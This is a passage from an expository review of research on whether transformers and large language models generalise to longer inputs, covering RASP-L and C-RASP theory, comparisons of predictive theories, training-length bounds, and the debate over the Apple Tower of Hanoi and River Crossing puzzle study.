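2. If the latest token is `>`, write *a*. If it is *b*, write the end-of-sequence token.
3. Otherwise, write the number after the latest one.

None of these steps depends on how many numbers the model has already written. Transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on counts of 100. Learned absolute encodings did not prevent this, because the researchers packed several examples into each training sequence, which trained the later positions too. The counts also started and ended anywhere between 0 and 155, so the models could learn the successor of every number they would need.

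*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying without repeats as tasks that have a short RASP-L program and on which transformers generalise well. Transformers generalised badly on ordinary addition, parity and copying with repeats, for which nobody had found such a program. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, so the conjecture is hard to refute with a task on which transformers fail. The paper instead gives programs that repeat the same RASP-L steps, with more repetitions for longer inputs, and trains transformers that can repeat their layers in the same way.

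Even if a short program exists, it may not be easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicts that large transformers start with a chaotic mixture of many computations, and that training would not necessarily find the short program among them.

### Programs that count

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaces "short program" with a condition that mathematicians can check. It uses C-RASP, the counting language from the first section, whose programs compare how often different things have occurred so far. For example, a string of brackets is properly nested if it meets two conditions:

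- at every point, there have been at least as many opening brackets as closing ones;
- at the end, the two counts are equal.

These comparisons work for strings of any length. Parity instead depends on whether a count is odd, which no single C-RASP program can decide for all lengths.

A program that can tell odd positions from even ones can easily test whether a string consisting only of *a*'s has an even length, by checking whether its last token is at an even position. Plain C-RASP has no such test. Information about position doesn't help with ordinary parity, because the symbols to count can be anywhere in the string.

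The framework's proof that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program holds only for an idealised learner. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes this learner as always picking the simplest transformer that fits every input up to some length. Real training adjusts weights step by step on a sample of inputs and may produce a different transformer.

Experiments have nevertheless supported the predictions. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* reports that, on a set of algorithmic tasks, ordinarily trained transformers generalised on the tasks that have a C-RASP program with positions and failed on the rest. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages with a C-RASP program. Accuracy on the other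 languages fell as the strings got longer, and this difference between the two groups persisted across seeds.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared C-RASP with six other theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, published in October 2026. They used each theory to predict whether each task it covers would be "easy" or "hard", then trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. They trained 135 models per task, one for each combination of three model sizes, nine position encodings and five seeds. They counted a task as easy if at least one model stayed above 90% at every size, after adjusting for guessing.

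The last two columns below count how many predictions about longer inputs came true, over 16 tasks.

| Theory | What makes a task easy | "Easy" predictions that held | "Hard" predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Comparing counts solves it | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| Star-free languages | It depends on the order of events, without periodic counting | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates solve it | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
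| BAPO | Later tokens need little information from earlier ones | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| TC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth that can also compare sums solve it | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| MPC | Many small machines solve it in a few rounds of messages | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| Sensitivity | Changing one input bit seldom changes the answer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

Altogether, 27 of 34 predictions that a task would be hard were correct, but only 33 of 68 predictions that a task would be easy were. Part of this gap arises because 10 of the 16 tasks turned out to be hard, so a theory that called every task hard would have been right on those 10. Of the six theories that cover all these tasks, only C-RASP did better, with 13. Altabaa and colleagues point out that predictions of ease usually rest on a hand-made solution or a loose upper limit, and neither ensures that training will find a solution.

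Several theories correctly predict that parity is hard for transformers, on the grounds that a transformer, as they model it, cannot compute parity at every length. That explanation does not account for these results, because the trained models failed even on eight-bit strings. After training on 65,536 examples, they got only 50–59% of a sample of those same examples right. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each occurred about 256 times in training, and the models could have succeeded by memorising them. The researchers suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the cause. According to that theory, good settings of the weights are isolated and hard for training to reach because changing any bit changes the parity.

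Transformers can learn parity under some conditions, since those trained with shifted indices, described earlier, did learn it at their training length. But when a model fails on its training data, its score on longer strings does not measure length generalisation.

No position encoding worked for every task. The sine and cosine encoding worked when a model had to look up a symbol by its address, and relative encodings worked when it had to find what followed the previous occurrence of the latest symbol. C-RASP wrongly predicted that this latter task would be hard, because C-RASP programs only count and cannot direct attention to a matching symbol. One of the 135 models succeeded on nested brackets of unlimited depth, and it had no position encoding.

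Questions in the look-up task asked only about places 0 to 19. Each address is a single token, so this limit kept untrained address tokens out of the test, but it also changed the task. C-RASP programs can solve the version with 20 addresses by handling each one separately, but they cannot solve the version in which the number of addresses grows. The researchers therefore did not use these results to judge the theories' predictions.

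The binary addition task had no index markers or shared position numbers, and the models failed on longer inputs. This agrees with the earlier results on decimal addition. The failure doesn't prove that transformers cannot represent the solution, because even on new sums of the training length, accuracy on large sums varied widely between seeds and was still improving with more data.

### How long the training strings must be

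The guarantee for C-RASP does not specify how long training inputs must be for a learner to generalise to longer ones. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length in general, and that even with fixed precision it can be exponential in program size (see the first section).

Such lengths can arise because a short program can contain a large number. For example, one program might accept every string, and another only strings with fewer than a million *a*'s. The second is hardly longer than the first, because a million takes only about 20 binary digits to write. The two agree on every string shorter than a million symbols, so no training or test set of shorter strings can distinguish them.

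In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reduced the sufficient number of examples from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program. They studied C-RASP programs of depth one and the version of C-RASP that corresponds to fixed-precision transformers. If two such programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description, such as "a million *a*'s, then *b*", even if the string itself is enormous. Fewer examples are enough because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings.

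Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP hypothesis. If parity only has to work for strings with at most 50 *a*'s, a C-RASP program can list the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The hypothesis then predicts success on longer strings, but transformers fail. They point out that this list grows with the cap on *a*'s, so the number of examples their bound requires grows exponentially with the cap. Checking whether a string has more than 50 *a*'s takes only one comparison, and in their experiments transformers generalised much better on such tasks.

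The bound gives a number of examples that is enough, so it doesn't prove that capped parity needs that many. The eight-bit experiment also suggests a cause other than a shortage of examples, because those models failed even though their training data contained every possible string.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) considers the length and number of training strings together, for fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. Suppose a rule gives a different answer once a string has contained fifteen 1s. A model can't learn this from strings of fewer than fifteen bits, however many it sees, because none of them contains fifteen 1s. Only one in 32,768 random strings of exactly fifteen bits does, compared with 57% of random strings of thirty bits.

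Henry and colleagues generalise this idea. For an alphabet of *s* symbols and a critical length *C*, which depends on the models, they bound the error on longer strings by a quantity proportional to

1 / (*N* · Pr[Bin(*K*, 1/*s*) ≥ *C*]),

where *N* is the number of training strings and *K* their maximum length. Bin(*K*, 1/*s*) is the number of successes in *K* tries that each succeed with probability 1/*s*. If *K* is below *C*, the probability is zero and there is no guarantee. With two symbols and *C* = 15, raising *K* from 15 to 30 reduces the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of almost 19,000. At greater lengths the probability is already close to 1, and more strings help more than longer ones. In one of their experiments, a few long strings likewise gave better results than many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

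These bounds are about training, but they also limit what can be proved with any finite test, because a model may follow a rule that changes just beyond the longest test input. Training may be unlikely to produce such a rule, especially if it favours simple programs, but ruling one out requires evidence about the model or how it learns.

### Does any error prove that the rule is missing?

In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) argues that for a rule without exceptions, "any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has not learned the rule". Wei gives the example of a child who understands addition, who does not occasionally calculate that 2 + 2 = 5. In Wei's view, a model that scores below 100% must have learned a statistical pattern that happens to match the rule on the training distribution.

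One error doesn't show that a model learned only a pattern from its training distribution, even if it shows that the model hasn't learned the rule, in the sense of answering every possible input correctly. People who understand addition would also make mistakes in a hundred-digit sum. A child adding 2 + 2 is a poor comparison because that sum has only one step.

Wei's account does not easily explain Zhou and colleagues' best result. An exact-match score of 98% on 100-digit sums means about one wrong digit in 5,000, if errors are independent. In most of the runs they examined, more than 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly across the number. A pattern that worked only at the training lengths should fail more systematically at two and a half times those lengths. A correct procedure with small random errors explains these results better,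 although the scores cannot prove it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* likewise does not predict perfect accuracy at arbitrary lengths, because training is noisy and computers have limited precision.

In other cases, Wei's diagnosis is right. Shintani's models treated the hundreds digit as a carry, which is a different rule rather than an occasional slip. Researchers have to look at which inputs a model gets wrong to tell whether it follows the wrong rule or applies the right one unreliably.

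Wei's own model reached 100% accuracy on million-digit numbers after training on 16 digits. It repeatedly applies the same small learned update to each position and its neighbours, and rounds the results to discrete states so that small errors cannot build up. This design gives a reason to expect the model to succeed at other lengths, which the score alone would not.

A model can also get a perfect score with a wrong rule. Suppose a model loses every carry that has to pass through six or more columns in a row. A carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten, so only about one random hundred-digit sum in 24,000 contains such a carry. On a test of a thousand random sums, the size Zhou and colleagues used for each length, this model would have about a 96% chance of scoring 100%. Testing it on a single sum chosen to include a long carry,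 such as 9,999,999 + 1, would reveal the mistake.

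## Large language models on longer puzzles: output limits and unknown training data

Zhou and colleagues trained their models on sums of at most 40 digits, so they knew that a 100-digit sum was longer than anything in training. Outsiders can't know whether a test problem is longer than anything a commercial language model was trained on. Its training text may include long sums, solved puzzles and even the benchmarks themselves. In tests of these models, "longer" therefore means only longer than the examples in the prompt, or a bigger version of the same puzzle.

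A language model can also write out its steps before answering, as the step-by-step models did on chains of functions, so a question with a one-word answer may need thousands of tokens of output. Output length is limited, and a model that needs more tokens than the limit allows will fail regardless of what it has learned.

### SCAN with pretrained models

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues reported 99.7% accuracy on SCAN's length split without doing any training of their own. A few worked examples led an OpenAI code-writing model to split each command into smaller ones and translate them from the simplest up. For "walk around left thrice", it could translate "walk left", then "walk around left", then the whole phrase. Ordinary step-by-step prompting reached only about 16%.

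Lake and Baroni's networks, trained from scratch, scored about 21% at best on this split. In the 2022 test, the model wrote repetitions as Python multiplications, which a program expanded, so unlike those networks, the model never had to write 48 actions or stop after the last one. SCAN had also been public for more than four years, and its commands may have been in the training text. The result is good evidence that a pretrained model can combine "around" and "thrice" when it works through the parts in order, but weak evidence about long outputs.

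Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmarks' training sets. They compared supervised training, in which the model learns to predict each token of the correct output, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes eight complete outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only exact matches, while the other gave partial credit for using the right actions and arranging them in the right pattern. The table gives percentage accuracy on two length splits.

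| Model and benchmark | Supervised | Reinforcement, exact match | Reinforcement, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SCAN | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, SCAN | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1, GeoQuery | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, GeoQuery | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped most at lengths close to those in training. On SCAN, this may have little to do with length, because most of the test commands without the missing "around … thrice" pattern are only just above the cutoff. But those commands make up only 19.8% of the test set, and three of the four reinforcement-learning averages are above that, so those models must have got some of the missing combinations right.

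Fu and Liu let the models answer several times and counted a success if any answer was right. With enough attempts, the difference between the two kinds of training mostly disappeared. The supervised models could often produce the correct output, but it was not their most likely one.

### The Apple puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The study, which came from Apple in June 2025, set off a long public argument. They mainly tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer, but also included versions of Claude and DeepSeek that do not.

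| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row with one empty square | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
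| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents so that no actor is with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

The researchers analysed 25 answers for each model and size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the moves in order, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

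As puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more working. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including an algorithm in the prompt didn't help with Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because following an algorithm should take less work than finding one.

For Checker Jumping, the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm in the prompt was a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully would have to write far more steps than the 24 in the solution.

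Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving ability beyond a certain complexity. They were more careful about comparing puzzles, because they say nobody can easily tell which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and they suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

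### Room for the answer

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the study had mistaken models' inability to write out every move for an inability to reason. The comment, written mostly by the model Claude Opus, estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. The table applies this estimate to the study's output limit.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
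|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could pass with 13 disks or more, even with perfect reasoning. The prompt also required the complete list whenever a model explored a solution in its working. A model that wrote the list once in its working and once in its answer would run out of tokens at 12 disks.

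The output limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes up 4% of the allowed tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and responded to the objection about length by reporting where the first wrong move occurred. With eight disks it was typically around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 out of 1,023. This is a good response because a list cut short by the token limit or by the model can still be correct up to its last move, whereas an illegal move at position 40 is a mistake.

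Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the need for long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each new prompt continuing from the position the model had reached. In ten trials per size, it still failed consistently from about eight disks. They attribute this to a weakness in the model's reasoning. But the model still had to get 255 moves right to solve eight disks, so occasional slips could have produced the same result.

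Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could carry out its steps. They may also have reproduced a program from their training data, since programs for this puzzle are easy to find online.

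The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the study had counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues also removed these puzzles, noting that most models had already failed with three pairs.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with those using a two-person boat, which can be solved for up to three pairs. Not all reasoning models, therefore, fail as early as those in the Apple study. Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty because more pairs make the solution longer, but a larger boat makes each crossing easier to choose.

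### Occasional slips and steps that go wrong repeatedly

A wrong list of moves can support three different claims about a model:

| Claim | Measurement that supports it |
|---|---|
| It was not allowed enough output | The full answer needs more tokens than the limit, and the moves are correct until the list breaks off |
| It cannot keep the procedure up without a slip | From correct positions, it nearly always gets the next step right, and its rare errors are scattered |
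| It cannot follow the procedure | From correct positions, it keeps getting certain steps wrong, usually in the same way |

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) made a measurement in *LEAD* that separates the last two. Their prompt included a strategy that identifies a good move from the current position, so the model did not need to search. Each call asked for only one move and the resulting position.

In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors at most 8% of the time at any step. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few. At those steps, it usually wrote the new board incorrectly, leaving out a checker from a long run of one colour. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker instead. Small transformers also have trouble copying lists with repeated symbols, as earlier sections described. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the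 checkers, much like the index markers for addition, but did not test this.

Repeated attempts can correct slips but not consistent errors. Suppose the model answers a step again and again until one answer leads by three votes. If it is right with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))³).

At an error rate of 8%, the vote goes wrong about once in 1,500 steps. At 60%, it goes wrong 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would raise that figure.

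Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this kind of voting, with one step per call, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors*, 2025). Failing at eight disks in a single answer is therefore poor evidence that language models can't follow the procedure, although much of the reliability came from voting and from using a fresh prompt for every step.

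The same method gave very uneven results for GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping. Scores are the percentages of puzzles solved.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per step | With voting | With overlapping predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, the model solved nearly all the 288-move puzzles and none of the 255-move ones. Tests of only sizes 14 and 16 would have shown almost no decline, while tests of only sizes 13, 15 and 17 would have shown a collapse. The score depended on whether a puzzle contained a step that this model usually got wrong.

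For the last column, the model wrote eight steps at a time whenever its single-step answers disagreed. The votes came from sequences that started at the current position and at the one before. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right in only half its attempts when it started at that step, but always when it started two or three steps earlier. So saying the model "cannot follow the procedure" may be too strong even for these steps.

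Single-step tests don't measure problems caused by the longer text itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) attributes the decline on long tasks to models' own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text and lead to more. In the Apple study, the first mistake in a final list already made the answer wrong, so later ones made no difference, but mistakes in the working could have affected the answer.

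Raju and Netrapalli kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied only *c*, the number of opening moves they asked for. They gave the models the rule for choosing each disk and labelled the disks at random so that the models could not recite a known solution. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and their formula for how errors accumulate in attention fitted the decline. They take this as evidence that the decline was not caused by a failure of reasoning.

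The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, because accuracy varied erratically with length. When the prompt specified one method for every length, the formula fitted again. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. If so, a smooth curve can support the explanation that failures come from slips, while an erratic curve is a reason to check whether the model's method changes with length.

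One finding from the Apple study is also hard to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. At a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move for any large number of disks, but Claude's came after move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with 12. With 25 answers per size, chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Larger puzzles seem to have made individual moves less reliable or changed Claude's approach.

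### Random puzzles for models of 2026

Puzzles that look unfamiliar may still have been in the training text, so *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses new, randomly generated ones. Each puzzle has a hidden list of terms, and each term names three of 12 bits. Each example turns every term on or off. A term counts if it is on and its three bits are all 1, and the example's label shows whether the number of terms that count is odd or even. The model receives 32 labelled examples and the first *g* terms, and has to find the next term.

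To do this, it can work out how the known terms affect each label, cancel their effect and see which three bits explain what remains. The procedure is the same for every *g*, but the work grows. With 255 known terms, about half are on in each example, so the 32 examples require around 4,000 small checks.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6, with and without the ability to run code. A guess would have a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

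| Known terms | Opus 4.8 | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 with code | Sol 5.6 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 46 |

Server errors ended four more of Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms. The successes with code show that both models could devise a procedure that works at every size tested, but without code they could not carry it through thousands of checks. The accuracies don't show whether they made a mistake or skipped part of the work.

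Koplow and colleagues let two smaller Qwen models solve a puzzle with code, then disabled code execution and asked for the next term. The working program was still in the conversation, and the models had three chances to revise their answers, but their accuracy stayed near chance, at 0.4% or less.

Models can't have memorised the answers to random puzzles, but they may have trained on many long calculations of a similar kind, so outside researchers can't tell which lengths were new to the models.

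### Written steps that carry over to longer problems

In a model trained from scratch, researchers can control both the lengths and the form of the written steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, extended the C-RASP theory of the previous section to transformers that write out steps, which can in principle carry out any computation. They prove that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, however, the theory guarantees length generalisation only for problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits that can compare sums. Transformers without written steps are already limited to that class.

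They identify two obstacles for a model: finding the right place again among many similar tokens, and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. To address the first, they give each place its own label, called a signpost, which generalises the index markers used in addition. To address the second, they have the model record every change along with the old value.

Suppose a switch starts at 0 and the record reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. The switch has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be at 1. The model can work this out from the counts alone, without finding the last entry. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both devices and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, the guarantee extends to everything a computer can compute. The guarantee still assumes the idealised learner described earlier.

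They also trained ordinary transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. For parity, the model writes "even", "odd", "even" and so on, with one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. For 1101, it writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd". This format worked well up to twice the training length, while a more ordinary way of writing the steps failed.

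When the task was to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts extended success to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. The results come from the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so they show what training can achieve with a good format but not how often it does so.

The same formats helped pretrained models that received no further training. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 five worked examples and tested them on rearrangements and logical formulas of 10 to 30 symbols. Using numbers as signposts generally raised accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without the numbers, some scores fell below chance because the models stopped following the instructions. Exact-match scoring would count that failure the same way as a wrong calculation.

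In the last experiment, the models read a program that repeatedly assigned new values to variables, and had to give the final values without writing out any steps. All three did much better when a comment beside each assignment recorded the old and new values. The comments repeated each new value, which may account for part of the improvement.
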